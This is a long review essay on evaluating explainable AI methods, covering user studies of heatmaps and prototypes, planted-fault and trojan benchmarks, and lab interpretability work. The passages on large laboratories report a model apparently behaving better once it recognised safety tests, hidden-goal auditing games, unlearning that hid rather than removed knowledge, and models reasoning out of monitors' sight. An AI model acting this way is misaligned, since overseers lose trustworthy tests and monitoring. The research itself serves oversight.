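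People should trust a model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, so more trust isn't always an improvement. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it. People also seem to value explanations for their own sake. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate model. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving.

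Doctors' opinions are also an unreliable guide to whether explanations are useful. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians. 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. Doctors' stated scepticism can also be misleading. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it in practice.

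Ratings are still useful because people may not use a tool they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance.

### Who takes part

Most of these participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for a few dollars. Critics reasonably ask how well their results apply to radiologists or engineers. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected expertise to matter, because experts can take in many facts as one unit, where a novice sees them separately. They thought a clinician might prefer a larger model that confirmed familiar knowledge to a smaller, more opaque one. Colin and colleagues list the user's expertise in machine learning among the factors their measure leaves out. Kim and colleagues say an ideal study of bird classifiers would recruit bird experts.

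Some evidence supports the critics. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which lay people who saw explanations were more inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong, while experienced physicians were more resistant. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. An experiment with crowd workers could therefore exaggerate either the danger or the benefit of an explanation for doctors.

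This is a good reason to choose participants carefully, but it doesn't count against usefulness as a standard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited lay people because lay people do use models to judge house prices. An explanation meant for radiologists should be tested on radiologists. So no method can have a single usefulness score that holds for everybody. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this and don't want a universal benchmark. They ask researchers to state the task, the users and the criterion for success each time.

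### Clinicians reading images

Dermatologists took part in two of the more careful studies. The first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), reported that explanations increased the doctors' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. The doctors were slightly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant.

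The second study had a simpler task and a better classifier. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The doctors first saw the images with only the classifier's diagnosis, and later saw them again with an added explanation, which marked a region and named a characteristic that dermatologists themselves use. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which was significant but amounted to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per doctor. Thirty-four doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Years of experience made no difference.

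The doctors all worked without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the evidence they cite comes from radiology. Some of the gain may also have come from agreeing with the classifier more often. Across the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, the doctors agreed with it 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. The classifier had scored 86.5% on the larger set the images came from, so doctors who deferred to it more would probably have become more accurate without getting better at spotting its errors.

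*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, both using explanations designed for that purpose. In another, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions researchers had deliberately made wrong.

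The figure of 23 out of 34 probably overstates the benefit of explanations. One of the successes is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heatmap added. Ud Din and colleagues count the whole rise as a positive result, but nearly all of it came from the prediction, and the heatmap's further gain was not significant. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of them to be at high risk of bias.

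The most realistic study in the review took place in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received an accurate AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses. This result would be hard to predict from experiments with crowd workers, who often have little information besides the explanation, whereas physicians have examined the patient and already have an opinion.

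However, expertise doesn't protect doctors from a bad model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

### What the studies cost

Paying participants is often a small part of a study's cost. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for an experiment on Grad-CAM with 50 people, which covers about seven minutes each at $12 an hour. Colin and colleagues reported a cost of about $50 for each method in each scenario, with about 30 people earning $1.40 each.

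Most of the work comes before the main experiment. Kim and colleagues had to build a separate interface for each kind of explanation and redesign it several times. Pilot studies showed that a complete ProtoTree overwhelmed people, so the team cut the task to the last two decisions and added practice exercises. They also hid the species names so that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. A mistake in this preparation can ruin the experiment, however many people take part.

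Later teams can avoid much of this work. Kim and colleagues published their code, and one of them has since used it to study explanations based on examples and concepts. In Colin and colleagues' design, each person sees only one method, so other researchers can test a new method and compare it with the published results without testing the old methods again.

Studies with experts are harder to arrange. The second dermatology study ran from December 2023 to June 2024, and its participants were unpaid but had the chance to be credited as collaborators. Few teams could do this for every new method, which is a good argument for testing on lay people first and reserving experts for the methods that do well.

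Another way to save money is to replace the participants with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries this with models that read both text and images, and checks whether they rank explanations in the same order as people did in earlier experiments. In one task, the models did so well without explanations that they had little room to improve, so their results couldn't show whether an explanation would help a person who needs one. Researchers also need results from people to know when to trust the models, so this approach could reduce the number of human studies but not replace them.

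### Useful but false explanations

The most serious objection is that a false explanation can help people by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Such a system would do very well in an experiment that tests whether people can catch its errors.

Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that an explanation may not have to be faithful if the user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The punctuation can then serve as a warning without describing the fault.

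Good experimental design can also rule out some other reasons why explanations might appear to help people. Colin and colleagues gave one group a control map computed from the photograph alone, without using the classifier. This group did about as well as people who saw no map, or slightly worse. The team also removed the explanations before testing people on new images. Otherwise, if a heatmap revealed the classifier's answer, people could have scored perfectly without learning how the classifier worked.

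Neither precaution proves that an explanation is true. The punctuation would still beat a control explanation in an experiment on catching errors, because it depends on whether the answer is right. A faithful explanation can also fail in an experiment because of how it is displayed, as happened with the apartment prices.

Supporters of this view mostly agree that faithfulness matters too. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases, though rarely sufficient, and want researchers to test for both faithfulness and usefulness. An auditor checking whether a bank's model uses race needs to know what the model computes. Even users who only want a warning that something may be wrong have some reason to care. If the developers retrain the system and it starts to highlight punctuation at random, people who have learned to rely on the highlighting will go on trusting it, because the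 original experiment gave them no reason to expect the change.

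## The view that methods should come first and be judged by the problems they solve

Some researchers would rather build explanation methods now and agree on a general definition of a good explanation later. They accept that a method must be shown to work, but they want to show this by using it to solve a problem, such as finding out why a classifier fails in a new hospital.

### The case for building first

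Moshkovitz and colleagues set out the main arguments for this view, though they want the opposite order. Models change quickly, and explanation research has to keep pace. Many existing methods are broken or misleading, and a standard built around them could keep them in use when researchers would do better to drop them and try something else. New methods can also give practitioners useful insights soon, while work on foundations may take years to do so. And in deep learning, people discovered architectures and algorithms that worked before there was a theory to explain them, and the theory still lags behind.

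Moshkovitz and colleagues reply to the first argument that by foundations they mean clear goals and rigorous evaluations that future methods would have to meet, not necessarily a codification of today's methods. This is reasonable, but a precise evaluation can still send researchers in the wrong direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team judged these tools by how accurately they could reconstruct a language model's internal activity from only a few dictionary entries. The scores improved, but nobody could say how a given amount of error affected what the tools could do. The team now thinks it would have made much faster progress by measuring performance on tasks.

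Their reply to the second argument, that neglecting foundations is short-sighted, is mostly a prediction. Their answer to the third is better. Deep learning could do without theory because it had clear signs of progress in more accurate predictions and converging benchmarks. Explanation research has no such signs, so they expect additional methods to increase the confusion.

The history of deep learning supports them more strongly than they say. Although the theory came late, a test was already in place. The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010, two years before a convolutional network won it and made deep learning famous. Practitioners also do not seem to be converging on the best explanation methods. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, respondents mentioned methods that score parts of the input 24 times, naming 16 different ones. Asked why they had chosen a method, 52.9% cited ease of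 implementation or good documentation and 47.1% popularity, while only 29.4% cited rigorous research.

But the answer doesn't rule out a signal for explanation research. Even if it's impossible to measure whether a method "explains" a network in general, it may be quite easy to measure whether it helps someone find a fault, and debugging was a goal for 52.9% of the same respondents. An engineer might therefore hold a version of the methods-first view in which researchers can try any method they like and judge it by testing whether it finds a planted fault or fixes one that matters.

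### Looking for faults in image classifiers

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means, such as the snow in photos of huskies. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues introduced one by placing birds against the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest, so that a network could classify the animals from the background alone.

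Because the team knew what the network had learned, they could compare each heatmap with a correct answer, which they defined in two ways. The simpler version gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. But a network may rely on only some of the background, so the second version weights each part of the background by the importance it receives when the animal is absent. The team measured the match with SSIM, the image-similarity index used in the randomisation tests. A heatmap of pure noise scored about 0.000003, so even a modest match would stand out.

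The heatmaps revealed the planted background, but they were less helpful with other bugs and couldn't conclusively identify mislabeled training images. Methods that alter the backward pass, such as Guided Backpropagation, also failed to show that someone had reset a network's upper layers.

The team then showed participants heatmaps from the plain derivative, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients under five conditions, which included a normal model and one that relied on the background. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. Ratings varied widely for the model that relied on the background. Participants based their decisions mainly on the predicted labels, so a fault visible in the heatmap often had little effect.

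One possible reason is that the researchers, unlike the participants, knew where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), also led by Adebayo, examines this difference for three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a model depends on a concept a person has named, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The team added signals such as a small tag, a stripe or a blur to the training images of one class, and checked that the resulting models relied on them.

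They asked three questions about each method:

- **Known signal.** If the user already suspects the tag and supplies pictures that contain it, does the explanation point to it?
- **Unknown signal.** If the user has only ordinary pictures, do the explanations for the faulty model look different from those for a sound one?
- **False alarm.** If the tag appears in a picture but the model ignores it, does the explanation wrongly blame the tag?

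Explanations often passed the first test but did badly on the second, especially when the signal was something like a blur, which has no outline for a heatmap to highlight. Heatmaps also raised false alarms. A user therefore can't conclude from a bright patch over a tag that the model uses it, or from a normal-looking heatmap that the model is sound.

The 2022 paper lists several earlier studies in which explanations exposed a model's reliance on spurious signals, but it notes that someone often already suspected those signals. Confirming a suspicion can still save an engineer a lot of time, though the engineer can also test it directly, for example by removing the tag and running the model again. Explanations would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody suspects, but they performed worst on those faults.

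In one exception, Grad-CAM helped participants in Colin and colleagues' study notice that the husky classifier relied on the background. But snow or grass behind a dog is large and easy to name, unlike a faint blur.

### Hidden triggers as a contest

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for fault-finding by planting 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule, learned from tampered training data, that makes the network give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger appears. The triggers were small patches such as a smiley face, textures applied to the whole picture, and ordinary objects such as a fork.

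The team first tested 16 heatmap methods under ideal conditions, on pictures that already contained the trigger. The methods only had to mark the trigger, but they often failed. The task would be harder in practice, since a user with such pictures would already have noticed the wrong labels and might well spot the smiley face without a heatmap.

They then tested seven methods that need no such pictures. These synthesise images or patterns that push the network towards a chosen label and are meant to resemble the trigger. People viewed the synthetic images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Casper and colleagues used the results to choose the best-performing approach and develop two new variants of it. This is how the methods-first view is supposed to work, with builders using a score to decide what to build next.

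The eight options make the task easier than real debugging because they narrow an unknown fault to a few known candidates. Someone who would never have thought of a fork might recognise vague prongs in a synthetic image once "fork" is on the list. A planted trojan is also unusually well defined, because developers train the network until the trigger works reliably. A natural flaw may be weak, depend on context or overlap with features the network ought to use. A method that can't find trojans is unlikely to find natural flaws, but success with trojans is much weaker evidence that it will succeed with natural flaws.

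Fixing a fault in a model is harder to fake than finding one. Lee and colleagues describe a model that graded knee osteoarthritis from X-rays by first predicting clinical findings that experts had named and then combining them. When experts corrected the predicted findings, the grades improved significantly. But part of that gain must come from the information the experts added, and any model that could accept their findings might have improved too. The approach also depends on a list of concepts that doesn't transfer easily to other tasks, or even other datasets.

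### The simplest method that works

If a method is to be judged by the problems it solves, the obvious question is whether something simpler would have solved them. Lee and colleagues give an example from language processing. Models seemed to have learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers showed them only one sentence of each pair, and the models could still often give the right answer, so they must have been using shortcuts in the data. Nobody had to look inside the models to discover this. (Lee and colleagues reply that people often find such shortcuts by luck or intuition, and hope that interpretability will make the search more systematic.)

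*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders. It tests two things people want to do with a concept in a language model: detect it in a text, and steer the model towards it.

One of the simple rivals was the difference in means. Take the model's internal activity h, a long list of numbers, for texts that contain the concept and for texts that don't. Then subtract the averages:

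w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it).

The method detects the concept in a new text by multiplying the text's activity by w, number by number, and adding up the results. It steers the model by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. For example, if the activity has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for texts about bridges and (1, 1) for other texts, then w is (2, 0). A new text with activity (2.5, 4) scores 5, compared with 6 for the average bridge text and 2 for the average other text. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

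Difference in means was among the best methods for detection, and writing the request into the prompt was the best way to steer a model. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this result as evidence that explanations based on these tools are inadequate for steering. Without simple methods for comparison, a successful demonstration of steering with an autoencoder would have looked like progress.

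The comparison isn't quite fair to autoencoders, because difference in means needs examples labelled for the concept, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels. The dictionary may therefore contain concepts that nobody thought to look for, and a benchmark whose concepts are chosen in advance doesn't measure this. Google DeepMind's team similarly concluded from its own tests that autoencoders are powerful for exploration, but that someone with a specific question will usually do better to collect data on it. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. But autoencoders did help to discover unexpected things, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. Because of these results, the team cut back its research on autoencoders.

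*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested individual neurons in language models whose weights are public. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity, so it can be used to steer the model without labels or extra training. The selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, they generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reporting only the keyword comparison would have made neurons look like the best detectors available. The results support *AxBench*'s finding that labelled data is hard to beat for detection, and they suggest that steering without labels doesn't require a learned dictionary.

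Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and the neurons helped to show how. Looking inside the models had an advantage over measuring accuracy alone, which would have made the training look successful.

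### Practical goals at the large laboratories

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have adopted something close to this view. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models, and tries the simplest methods first. Projects that begin out of curiosity are also supposed to end with a proxy task, after an exploratory phase that ideally lasts two weeks.

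Its main example is Anthropic's testing of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

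The result mattered to a decision about a real model, which is true of few heatmap studies. But disturbing a model's internal activity in any direction might also make it misbehave more. DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One natural control would be to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

The team also warns that researchers can optimise a proxy until it stops measuring anything important. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie. The team thinks a better proxy is a game in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group, which hasn't been told the goal, tries to discover it. This game works like the trojan benchmark, except that it uses a language model instead of an image classifier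 and doesn't provide a list of options.

Anthropic has since tested a new tool on a task of this kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from the description. AI agents given these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines, which means they still failed at least 85% of the time. Comparing a tool with a simple baseline shows whether it adds anything, but not whether anyone should rely on it.

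Success in the game also does not establish that each description is true. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the internal state means. Training therefore rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In principle, the second copy could recover the state from quirks of wording that a human reader would misunderstand. Dubach reports that training began with examples in which another model had imagined what such thoughts might be, which is partly why the descriptions sound like thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which is sensible given how persuasive fluent text can be.

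*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change of direction at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so people who monitor a model by reading its output may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

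Lindsey reports that tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. He writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but that they can catch problems that monitoring of outputs misses. The methods-first view depends on this last claim, which researchers could test by counting the planted or confirmed problems that the monitors catch and a careful reader of the outputs doesn't, along with the false alarms.

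Critics of the practical turn worry that it will discourage important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be used for, and a requirement that research prove useful within a few years might have excluded their work. DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding itself. For example, a researcher who thinks that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests can predict that removing that direction will make the model comply, and then test the prediction. This answers the general worry about basic science, but probably not the worry about research that takes ten years to produce its first prediction.

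Some researchers also think the laboratories are giving up on full explanation too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that much of the field misread the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and others had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, which Borowski and colleagues studied under the name GoogLeNet. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

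Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, since none of the newer networks they tested was easier for participants to understand than GoogLeNet. Both findings could be right, because the networks and layers differ and a neuron that an experienced researcher finds easy to interpret may still be hard for other people to predict. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and running Zimmermann's task on Cammarata's improved network would be a good way to test it.

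## Whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones

A common claim is that people can better judge whether a classifier's label is right if they see why the classifier chose it. This claim is specific enough to test, and Kim and colleagues built HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to test it. They believe HIVE was the first study to test heatmaps and prototypes on the same task.

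### Nineteen studies and two tasks

HIVE consists of 19 studies, each testing one method on one task with 50 participants. The participants were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most knew little about machine learning. All four methods explained bird classifications, and Grad-CAM and BagNet also explained classifications of everyday objects from ImageNet.

The team hid the class names in most of the studies so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Using birds served the same purpose, because few lay people can tell 200 species apart.

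In the agreement task, participants saw ten predictions one at a time, five correct and five incorrect, each with its explanation. They rated each prediction on a four-point scale, from confident that it was wrong to confident that it was right. The top two ratings count here as accepting the prediction. If people accept wrong predictions as often as right ones, the task refutes the claim that an explanation looks more convincing when the prediction is right.

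In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and were asked to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. This task could refute the claim that the explanations give people enough information to find the right answer. Because participants had to choose exactly one prediction, a general willingness to believe the model could not affect their scores.

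### Ability to discriminate, or a habit of saying yes

With Grad-CAM on birds, participants accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones.

There are two possible reasons for accepting so many wrong predictions. Participants may be unable to tell them from right ones, or they may say yes whenever they are unsure. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It assumes that each prediction looks right to some degree, that correct predictions look right to a higher degree on average, and that a person says yes above some personal threshold. Let H be the share of correct predictions a person accepts and F the share of incorrect ones. Then

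d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the person tells right from wrong, and 0 means not at all. The second, c, measures the lean, and a negative value means a lean towards yes.

For Grad-CAM on birds, z(0.724) is 0.595 and z(0.672) is 0.445, so d′ is about 0.15 and c is about −0.52. In a test where half the predictions are right, a person with a d′ of 0.15 and no bias toward either answer would judge about 53% of them correctly. A d′ of 0.5 corresponds to 60%, and a d′ of 2 to 84%.

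| Method and pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

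The values in the last two columns are approximate. They were calculated from the published group means, and Kim and colleagues did not report them. A proper analysis would calculate d′ for each participant, and participants varied a great deal. With 50 people per study, each d′ could easily be off by 0.3.

Even so, the calculation shows more clearly than the percentages that participants leaned towards yes with every method but varied in their ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. On birds, the results for Grad-CAM and ProtoTree are consistent with no such ability, while BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people a little. Neither heatmap method was consistently better, since Grad-CAM did better on ImageNet than on birds and BagNet did better on birds.

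To check whether ProtoTree had done badly because the task ignored its tree structure, Kim and colleagues ran another version in which participants picked the first step in the tree they disagreed with. Overall accuracy was 52.8%, not significantly better than chance. Participants understood decision trees in general, as shown by their 86.5% score on a practice tree that sorted fruit.

Adding three photographs of the predicted class to the agreement task made more difference. In this version, described in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, d′ on birds rose from 0.15 to 0.62 with Grad-CAM and from 0.50 to 0.84 with BagNet, by the same rough calculation. Perhaps the main problem had been that people didn't know what the predicted species looks like. No study showed the photographs without a heatmap, so the photographs alone may have been enough.

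### Picking one prediction out of four

These are the average scores in the distinction task:

| Method and pictures | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% |

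On birds, Grad-CAM was nearly useless in the agreement task but has the best score in the distinction task, probably because of how the heatmaps were displayed. The team scaled the four heatmaps together, so the map for the model's preferred class tended to be the brightest. A participant who always chose the brightest map would do very well when the model was right and very badly when it was wrong.

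The team also asked participants which class the model had predicted, and the answers support this reading. When shown Grad-CAM explanations for bird photographs, participants identified the model's prediction for 69.2% of the photographs it classified correctly and 53.6% of those it misclassified. For the misclassified photographs, however, they identified the true species no more often than they would have by guessing.

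Because the explanations were so complex, the team tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only on photographs that the model had classified correctly. The results therefore can't show whether prototypes help people catch mistakes. Participants may have scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet by recognising which species the model had predicted.

BagNet always predicts the class with the most evidence in its heatmap, so participants could find the model's answer by picking the reddest map. On birds, they managed this for only 50.4% of the photographs that the model got right and 30.0% of those it got wrong, because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar. Even an explanation that is part of the model's computation can therefore be too subtle for people to read.

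Showing participants the true label of each ImageNet photograph didn't help either. Scores on correctly classified pictures fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label led people to favour maps that neatly covered the named object, although neat coverage is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right.

### Similar to the model, similar to people

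For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, participants also rated from 1 to 4 how closely each prototype resembled the matching part of the photograph. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Neither was significant, and the team concluded that people and the model judge similarity differently. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, imply that each correlation was computed from only about ten data points. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. The team also writes that it found no significant *negative* correlation, presumably because it gave the closest prototype a rank of 1, so that agreement would produce a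 negative correlation. If so, −0.52 means people and the model agreed moderately, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable because people use the scale so differently. But participants applied their own ratings consistently. With ProtoPNet, they rated the prototypes of classes they judged correct 2.9 on average, and those of classes they judged incorrect about 2.0. They seem to have understood that they should judge by resemblance.

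After the task, participants learned their scores, and many were disappointed. One wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!" They still would give up explanations only for a model that was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points depending on the risk.

These figures probably overstate how much people value explanations. Participants asked for the largest margins, up to 17.6 points, when they had been using BagNet on ImageNet, the least accurate model in the study. Some also wrote that they needed more accuracy when more was at stake. Their answers therefore partly reflect how accurate they thought any model should be.

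### The missing comparison

Kim and colleagues conclude that their results reveal confirmation bias, and that explanations "engender human trust, even for incorrect predictions". Participants did tend to judge predictions correct, but all of them saw explanations, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused this tendency.

People may lean towards judging a prediction correct simply because they expect software to work. This is fairly reasonable, since the bird classifier behind the Grad-CAM heatmaps was right about 81% of test photographs, and someone who knew only that would do best by accepting every prediction. The error rate in the study was higher only because the team chose predictions so that half were wrong.

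The team says in a footnote why it left out a group without explanations. Participants didn't see the class names, so without explanations they would have had no relevant information, and the team compared the results with chance instead. The argument is fair for discrimination, since people with no information should have a d′ of zero, but it doesn't apply to participants' lean toward one answer.

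HIVE's results don't show whether the heatmaps made people more likely to accept predictions. Suppose 50 people had seen only the bird photographs and been told that the model had chosen a species for each. If they had accepted 70% of both the correct and the incorrect predictions, d′ would have been 0 and c about −0.52, the same bias toward accepting as in the Grad-CAM group. The heatmaps would then have added nothing to people's trust. If they had accepted 50% of each, the heatmaps would have accounted for the whole bias.

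The photographs may also help participants tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A bird half hidden by leaves is harder to identify, so participants might guess that the model got it wrong. Testing a group without explanations would have measured how well people can discriminate from the photographs alone. This matters because the d′ was only 0.15, which is small enough that the photographs might account for it.

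*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. HIVE measured only people's accuracy with explanations.

### Heatmaps against similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier's labels were right, either for ImageNet pictures or for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Every participant saw the label, the classifier's confidence in it, a short definition and three sample pictures of the class. One group received nothing more. Each of the others also received one of the following:

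- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best supports the label
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network considered most similar to the photograph
- a control heatmap from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without consulting the classifier

The table covers ordinary photographs, about half of which the classifier had labelled correctly. As before, d′ is a rough calculation from group averages.

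| Group | Dog predictions accepted | Dogs, d′ | ImageNet predictions accepted | ImageNet, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.7% | 0.47 | 62.3% | 1.34 |
| Control heatmap | 62.7% | 0.46 | 62.0% | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 69.1% | 0.50 | 64.3% | 1.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.3% | 0.35 | 63.0% | 1.37 |
| Most similar pictures | 73.4% | 0.39 | 63.6% | 1.58 |

Without any explanation, people accepted 66.7% of the dog predictions. Grad-CAM raised this by 2.4 percentage points and the similar pictures by 6.7. On ImageNet, none of the explanations raised acceptance by more than two points. Participants in HIVE had neither labels nor confidence scores, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they make it likely that much of the tendency to accept predictions in HIVE would have been there without the explanations.

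With ImageNet's everyday objects, the similar pictures helped people most. The full test also included adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. Across all the images, people who saw similar pictures were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% for no explanation. The advantage over Grad-CAM was significant. When the classifier was wrong, the similar pictures often looked plainly different from the photograph, while a heatmap tended to mark the main object whether or not the label was right.

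Across all the dog images, people's accuracy fell from 61.7% without an explanation to 57.2% with similar pictures and 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation, both significant drops. The classifier usually confused breeds that look nearly identical, so the closest pictures of the wrong breed made its mistake seem plausible.

The control heatmap, which was drawn without using the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets of pictures, so little of Grad-CAM's benefit can come from what it reveals about the classifier.

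Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do if right and wrong predictions were as common as they are in practice. By this estimate, people who saw similar pictures scored highest on dogs (82.9%) and were the only group to beat the classifier working alone with a confidence cut-off (81.1%). Yet on the photographs split evenly between right and wrong predictions, they had a lower d′ than people who saw no explanation. The classifier labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, and people who saw similar pictures accepted 97% of these labels. They rejected only 19% of its confident mistakes, compared with 26% for people who saw no explanation.

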